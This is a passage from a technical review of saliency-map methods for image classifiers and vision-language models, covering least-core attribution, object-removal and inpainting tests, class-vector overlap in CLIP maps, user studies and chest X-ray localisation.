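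The usual argument for the least core is also weaker for images. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, proposed it for explaining machine learning models and found it especially suitable for paying people who supply data. If a group of suppliers gets less than its data are worth alone, it has a reason to leave. Image patches cannot leave, so the requirement that every set of patches get at least what it reaches alone needs another justification. Nagarajan and colleagues justify it by pointing out that it makes the scores respond to harm in the contexts where the evidence for the class is strongest.

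### Cost, ties and sampling

The least core has one condition for every set of patches, and the number of sets doubles with each extra patch. Kera and colleagues needed about five minutes to solve a 24-player problem with all of its conditions. The 49 patches in the ImageNet study form over 33 million times as many sets as 24 players do. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore used a sample of the conditions, as Yan and Procaccia had proposed.

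Yan and Procaccia prove that with enough samples, the resulting scores very probably satisfy all but a small fraction of the conditions. That fraction can still include the condition the gap theorem needs, which is the one for the set of everything except the distractor. In the marker experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues sampled 6,400 of the $2^{64}$ possible sets of patches, including each patch in a set with probability one half. The chance that they sampled the set of all patches outside the marker is practically zero. The lower scores they found are real, but they don't follow from the theorem, because its proof uses a condition that the computation almost certainly left out.

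Kera and colleagues tested sampling in artificial games where the harmful players are known. In one series of 14-player games, two players were harmful, but only when all 12 useful players were present. They ranked the players by score and measured how well the ranking separated each group from the rest, where 1 is perfect separation. When the least core used all conditions, separation was 1.000 for both groups. With a random tenth of the conditions, it fell to 0.719 for the useful players and 0.112 for the harmful ones. In another set of games, where the harm often appeared in more contexts, separation for the harmful players fell only to 0.879. Sampling thus worsens the ranking most where the harm is rare, which is also where the least core is supposed to have its advantage.

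Even with every condition, the least core usually contains many solutions, and a user has to choose one. In the game with the bonus of 60, a standard solver gave one distractor +5 and the other −25, although the two are identical. Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squares, as Nagarajan and colleagues did for the photographs, gave each distractor −10, but it also gave all four useful players 17.5, despite their different contributions. Kera and colleagues recommend the nucleolus, which minimises the largest shortfall, then the second largest, and so on. It ranked the useful players correctly, with scores from 13.5 to 21.5. Kera and colleagues also developed a faster approximation to the nucleolus, the entropic least core, but in the tests it too needed all the conditions to identify harmful players reliably.

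Results outside image classification are also mixed. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated Yan and Procaccia's experiments on valuing training examples. The sampled least core was better than the Shapley value at finding the most valuable examples but similar or worse in the other tasks, and the Shapley value detected about 50 per cent more of the wrongly labelled examples. Wrongly labelled examples are not necessarily contextual distractors, so the result is limited evidence about flags and fires, but it is another case where the sampled least core had trouble with harmful inputs.

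If the user suspects a particular object, occlusion is enough to find out whether it lowers the score in the full photograph. The Shapley value and the least core are more useful when nobody knows which region to test, but then the least core has too many conditions to check them all.

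## Using saliency maps on cluttered photographs and medical images

When a photograph's saliency map for "dog" highlights a bicycle, either the map or the classifier may be at fault. Researchers have added objects to images and found that models react to objects unrelated to the task, so a user can't assume that the map is wrong. The user can usually check in a few minutes by removing the bicycle and running the classifier again.

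### Models that react to unrelated objects

An early demonstration used object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. In many positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book it had found before, and relabel a chair as a couch.

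They then measured the effect on 29 images by moving a pasted object across each one in steps of 5 pixels. For each position, they matched the detector's boxes with those for the original image and averaged the overlap. They counted a position as affected if the average fell below 0.5. This happened in 20.6 per cent of positions, but in only 4.5 per cent when the pasted object covered none of the original detections, so most of the disruption probably came from hiding parts of other objects. With a threshold of 0.99, the figures rise to 75.6 and 22.4 per cent, but shifting a 100-pixel-wide box by one pixel is enough to fail that threshold.

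Even the 4.5 per cent may overstate how much an unrelated object affects a classifier. Detectors, unlike classifiers, discard boxes that overlap with a higher-scoring one, so a single change can cause others further away. Pasting in an object also leaves abrupt edges that ordinary photographs don't have.

In 2022, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, tested classifiers directly. Their dataset, RIVAL10, contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with an outline of the object in each. They added random noise either to the object or to the background and compared the resulting accuracies, $a_{fg}$ and $a_{bg}$. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, divides the gap by the largest gap possible for the same average accuracy $\bar a$:

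$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)} .$$

If accuracy is 90 per cent with a noisy background and 70 per cent with a noisy object, the average is 80 per cent and the RFS is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A negative value means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise in the object does.

Every model classified over 90 per cent of the clean test images correctly. On average, noise on the object reduced accuracy more than noise in the background, but for ships and birds the reverse was often true. ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks had the lowest RFS. Singla and Feizi had searched for spurious features in a network of this type, so they may have found more such features than an ordinary network would use. The saliency maps alone did not reveal these differences between models.

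RIVAL10 shows reliance on context in general, rather than on unrelated objects specifically. A ship's background, for example, is mostly water, which is related to the ship. Both studies also used models that are now old. More recent tests are mostly of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text.

For *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) took 4,050 photographs with one main object and used an image generator to add one to four other objects. People then checked that the main object had stayed the same. The researchers avoided simply pasting objects in because models' responses to pasted images included comments that the image might be a composite.

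Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters became less accurate as the number of added objects grew. Accuracy fell most when the objects were associated with a different class, such as a bird cage next to a vehicle, and fell little or not at all when they fit the class, such as a bird cage next to a bird. This suggests that the models used the added objects as evidence, since clutter alone should have reduced accuracy in both cases.

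Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, looked for the same kind of reliance in unedited photographs. They had GPT-4 list things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and used a detector to find photographs of the object with and without them. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0 per cent of the objects when the associated thing was present and 67.6 per cent when it was absent. Part of this gap may have other causes, because a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or harder to see. They also chose the associated thing with the largest gap for each object, which inflates the average gap.

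Irrelevant content can distract a model even after it has found the relevant content. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, gave three open models extra images alongside the one a question was about. Accuracy fell even when the models correctly identified the relevant image. If the same is true of objects within one image, a saliency map that peaks on the right object does not rule out interference from the others.

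These are small open models, except for GPT-4o-mini, which is an older commercial one. The effect may be weaker in the strongest current models.

### Removing the highlighted object

Suppose the dog logit is 9.0 and the "dog" map highlights a bicycle. The user can test whether the bicycle mattered by using an inpainting program to replace it with plausible background, then running the classifier again. The test compares logits because the probability of "dog" also depends on the "bicycle" logit. If the dog logit drops only to 8.9, the bicycle hardly mattered in this photograph, and the map is wrong to present it as important. If the logit drops to 6.0, the classifier did use the bicycle, and the highlight is correct.

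The drop to 6.0 could also come from the editing itself. To check this, the user replaces a control region of the same size that contains neither the dog nor the bicycle. This table gives invented logits for three possible outcomes.

| Image | Map error | Real use | Damage from editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Bicycle replaced | 8.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Control region replaced | 8.9 | 8.8 | 6.3 |

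In the last column, replacing a piece of lawn lowers the logit almost as much as replacing the bicycle, so we learn little about the bicycle from the test. A single control region may be unusual, so it is better to use several. If replacing each of ten controls lowers the logit by between 0 and 0.3, a drop of 0.1 is within the normal range and a drop of 3.0 is far outside it. The controls should also contain some detail, because replacing smooth lawn with more lawn barely changes the pixels, whereas replacing a bicycle changes thousands of them.

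Next, the user computes the map again without the bicycle. If the area is still bright, something else causes the brightness, perhaps feature-map cells that respond to the dog beside it. If the brightness disappears while the logit stays at 8.9, the method reacts to the bicycle even though the prediction does not depend on it.

A logit of 8.9 has other possible explanations. The photograph may contain a second bicycle that provides the same evidence, in which case the test has to remove both. The lawn that replaced the bicycle may also have offset the effect of removing it. For example, the bicycle might have added 2.0 to the dog logit, while the lawn adds 1.9 because dogs are often on lawns. Repeating the test with a different background, such as pavement, would reveal this.

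The result also applies only to the complete photograph. RISE and Shapley values can correctly credit a bicycle that affects the logit only when the dog is covered. The user can test for this by hiding the dog and comparing the logits with and without the bicycle. If removing the bicycle from the full photograph raises the logit, say to 10.0, the bicycle is a contextual distractor, and a map that shows it as support for "dog" misrepresents its effect in the full photograph.

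Adding an object is the reverse of this test and shows how a model handles unfamiliar clutter. The added object must not cover the target or provide evidence of its own. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) applies similar rules to mathematical diagrams. Each added label must not be needed for any correct solution, hide the relevant facts or equal the answer.

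### How the fill can mislead

Removing an object from an image requires putting something in its place, and the replacement may affect the model. In one example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blacking out everything except the cat changed the label to "cat", but filling the area outside the cat's box with random noise changed it to "dog". Both edits removed the same surroundings, so a user who had tried only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the surroundings affected the label.

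A black or grey fill is easy to reproduce, but it creates a shape the network may never have seen in training. If the fill follows the object's outline exactly, it also leaves a silhouette, so a blacked-out bicycle still looks like a bicycle. Filling a rectangle around the object avoids this but may hide part of the dog.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedFocus, which is essentially an automated removal test. It hides each of 11 anatomical regions in turn, such as the heart or the left lung, as well as some combinations of them. It reports the region whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer.

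Xiong and colleagues compared fills by how well the reported region matched the area that experts had marked. With black fill, hiding a rectangle gave a mean IoU of 37.9 per cent and hiding the exact outline gave 33.8. With inpainting, the shape made almost no difference (32.3 and 32.7). This would be expected if silhouettes were the problem, since inpainting leaves none, but they did not test that explanation. Their scores also don't prove that black is the better fill for measuring an effect, because they only measure agreement with the experts' markings.

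Inpainting looks more natural, but the program may add evidence. When filling a hole beside a dog, it might draw a lead or the rest of the dog's tail. Xiong and colleagues tested an extreme version of this on a subset of their images, replacing each region with signs of a different disease. The mean IoU was 32.2 per cent, compared with 41.1 for inpainted healthy tissue and 45.6 for black fill.

They also used a control region, made by reflecting the selected rectangle through the centre of the image. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the selected region hidden and 0.57 with the control hidden. The comparison favours the selected region, because MedFocus picks it for causing the largest drop. A fairer control would be the largest drop among an equal number of random rectangles. For a yes-or-no question, 0.57 is also close to chance, so hiding the control may itself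 have lowered the probability. Or the control may have contained real evidence, since the reflection of a rectangle over one lung often falls on the other.

A user with only one photograph can at least try two very different fills, such as inpainting and a blurred rectangle. If the logit falls to about 6.0 with both fills and the controls stay near 9.0, the fill probably did not cause the drop.

### Asking for the map of another class

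Users can often find a problem before editing the image by comparing maps for different classes. In the example, the user would request maps for "dog", "bicycle" and something not in the picture, such as "sheep". If the bicycle is equally bright on all three, its brightness isn't evidence that it matters for "dog" in particular.

In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) studied saliency maps for CLIP and similar models. CLIP represents the image and each class name as vectors, and scores each class by how closely its vector aligns with the image's. For a photograph of a horse and a dog, several saliency methods produced maps for "sheep" that highlighted the animals.

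They explain this by the similarity of the class vectors. If a map depends linearly on the class vector, as they assume, the map $V_B$ for class B contains a scaled copy of the map for class A:

$$V_B = \cos(\theta_{AB})\, V_A + V_{B\perp A},$$

where $\theta_{AB}$ is the angle between the two class vectors and $V_{B\perp A}$ is the map for the part of B that is unrelated to A. Among the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the cosine averaged 0.59 and was never below 0.09. With a cosine of 0.6, a dog that gets 10 on the "dog" map contributes 6 to the "sheep" map, unless the second term cancels it.

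These highlights, which Bilgiç and colleagues call hallucinations, may be faithful, like the "person" map of the two birds. The class score has the same linear form, so a dog does raise CLIP's score for "sheep", and the map may be showing that increase.

One remedy removes from the class vector whatever it shares with a list of other class names. This helps a viewer tell objects apart, but like other forms of subtraction, it can hide the influence of an irrelevant object, such as a bicycle that raises the model's score for "dog".

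They also tested whether people could read the maps. The 200 participants saw heatmaps for 50 photographs, each containing at least two different objects, and had to guess which object the map was for or answer "none of them". Participants guessed correctly more often with the altered maps. The task favoured the method, because the list of possible answers named only the two objects in the picture and one absent object. The study included no photographs of single objects for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the second object had confused people to begin with.

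### How well people work with the maps

Localisation scores would be more useful if they predicted whether a map helps its users. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay users and 11 experts. The lay users saw a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 gave it and the model's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar training images instead.

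On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the classifier alone reached 80.8 per cent accuracy, using a rule that accepted its label whenever its confidence was high enough. People who saw only the label and the confidence reached 84.8 per cent, and people who saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8 per cent. On photographs of dog breeds, which lay users know much less about, people working with the classifier did worse than the classifier alone (76.5 against 81.1 per cent), with or without heatmaps.

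The pointing game, IoU and a related localisation score all correlated poorly with the teams' accuracy. One of the heatmaps came from a program that finds the most prominent object in an image and ignores the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues included adversarial images, people using this heatmap were right in 72.1 per cent of the ImageNet cases, compared with 72.6 per cent for Grad-CAM and 73.9 per cent for extremal perturbations, and the differences were not statistically significant. Much of the benefit of a heatmap may therefore come from pointing people to the main object, which requires no information about the classifier.

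Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*. Their 166 participants each saw maps from either Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation, and used them to estimate, among other things, how accurate a classifier was. Grad-CAM improved their performance the most, but guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the three groups. People evidently didn't notice which maps were helping them, so whether a user finds a map convincing is a poor check.

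Neither study isolates the effect of clutter. Most ImageNet photographs have one main subject, and neither team varied the number of other objects. Their results are a reason to doubt localisation scores in general, and the scores may be even less informative on crowded images.

### Chest X-rays with several findings

A chest X-ray can show fluid, an enlarged heart and a pacemaker at the same time, and a model may score each one separately. If doctors have already treated a collapsed lung with a tube, a classifier could learn to recognise the tube. A saliency map for "collapsed lung" that highlights the tube would then look wrong even though it accurately shows what the classifier relies on.

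Most medical evaluations compare saliency maps with areas that radiologists have outlined. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on X-rays showing a collapsed lung or pneumonia. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel in the outlined area has a higher attribution than every pixel outside it.

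| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed average of the annotated areas | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The fixed average is the same map for every patient. Only XRAI, which scores whole regions, located the findings significantly better than this map in either task. But XRAI's maps also changed too little when Arun and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, so they were not very sensitive to what the network had learned.

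This is evidence of poor localisation in general. Arun and colleagues looked at one finding at a time and did not compare X-rays with and without other findings. Grad-CAM's coarse maps also tend to merge several separate spots into one large patch, and the method is usually worst at locating small findings and those with complicated outlines. These problems depend on the target itself, so they don't show how a second, unrelated finding affects the map.

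Xiong and colleagues came closer to separating the map's errors from the model's. They asked six vision-language models about findings that experts had marked, such as evidence of fluid on an X-ray. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an inpainting program removed the finding, and gave the same answer when the program edited everything outside the marked area. In the remaining 3,940 cases, the model needed the marked area for its answer, so a map that leaves it out is wrong.

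Depending on the model and the dataset, only 1.4 to 20.3 per cent of the questions passed all three tests. With direct answers on one dataset, Gemma3-4B answered 84.7 per cent of the questions correctly, but only 3.0 per cent of all questions passed. All questions were about findings that were present, so the correct answer was always "yes", and a model that tends to say "yes" would do well without using the image much. The inpainting may also have left traces of the finding. The low pass rate therefore doesn't show that the model usually relied on other parts of the X-ray.

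None of the 11 existing methods reliably located the marked area. On the same dataset, the best had a mean IoU of 39.2 per cent, but it got this score by highlighting nearly the whole image. Grad-CAM scored 34.5, occlusion 22.2 and integrated gradients 11.7. MedFocus scored 54.3, partly because it chooses among anatomical regions that the dataset defines. On another dataset, with much smaller marked areas, it only narrowly beat occlusion, by 14.9 to 13.6.

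The scores are low partly because of how the maps were converted into boxes. Xiong and colleagues kept only the brightest tenth of each map and drew boxes around it, although the marked area in the first dataset filled about 39 per cent of the image. When they chose the threshold separately for each method and model, the average IoU of integrated gradients across all datasets rose from 13.2 to 26.4 per cent, still well below MedFocus's 37.9 per cent.

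The design is better for finding evidence that a map missed than for finding false positives. Edits outside the marked area left the answer at "yes", but the model's confidence could have dropped from, say, 0.95 to 0.60 without changing that answer, so a map that highlights something outside that area may be partly correct. Like the other X-ray studies, this one doesn't compare images that have few findings with images that have many, so the effect of clutter on medical maps remains largely unmeasured.

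### What a user can infer

When a saliency map highlights an object, that is a reason to test whether the object affects the classifier's output. The highlight alone does not justify distrusting the classifier, because most methods in BAM and SMERF highlighted objects that barely affected the output. But dismissing the highlight as noise would be just as risky, because GPT-4o-mini depended heavily on objects that usually accompany the target.

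An object that looks dark in a saliency map may still affect the model's output. In the X-ray cases, where the model was shown to use the marked area, the boxes from integrated gradients covered on average only 21.6 per cent of that area. With a tuned threshold, boxes from the same kind of map covered 75.5 per cent. Anyone arguing that a model ignored an object should at least change the map's colour scale first and, whatever that shows, then remove the object from the image to see whether the output changes.

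A saliency map that highlights only the dog does not show that the label is correct or that the classifier used only the dog. The heatmaps in the study by Nguyen and colleagues that did not depend on the classifier would have looked just as reassuring. For finding the dog or the diseased tissue, a network trained to locate them is the better tool, as the X-ray results of Arun and colleagues show.

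One photograph is also weak evidence of how the classifier behaves in general. If removing the bicycle lowers the dog logit from 9.0 to 6.0, the classifier used the bicycle in that photograph. Testing whether it generally depends on bicycles to recognise dogs requires many photographs with and without bicycles, similar to what Hosseini and colleagues did.

Saliency maps are still useful for deciding what to test. Moayeri and colleagues sorted photographs by how well the maps matched the objects' outlines, and so found background features that the models relied on. A map that is wrong half the time can be good enough for this, since a false lead results in only one more removal test. Omissions are more dangerous, because if the map leaves out something the model uses, nobody thinks to test it.

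A saliency map may not save time if the user already has a list of candidate regions. MedFocus took 1.65 seconds per X-ray to test all its regions, compared with 0.53 for Grad-CAM and 7.60 for integrated gradients. For photographs, a user could outline every object with a program and remove the objects one by one instead of using a map. Maps are most useful for finding things the list would miss, such as a watermark, a texture or a mark left by the scanner.
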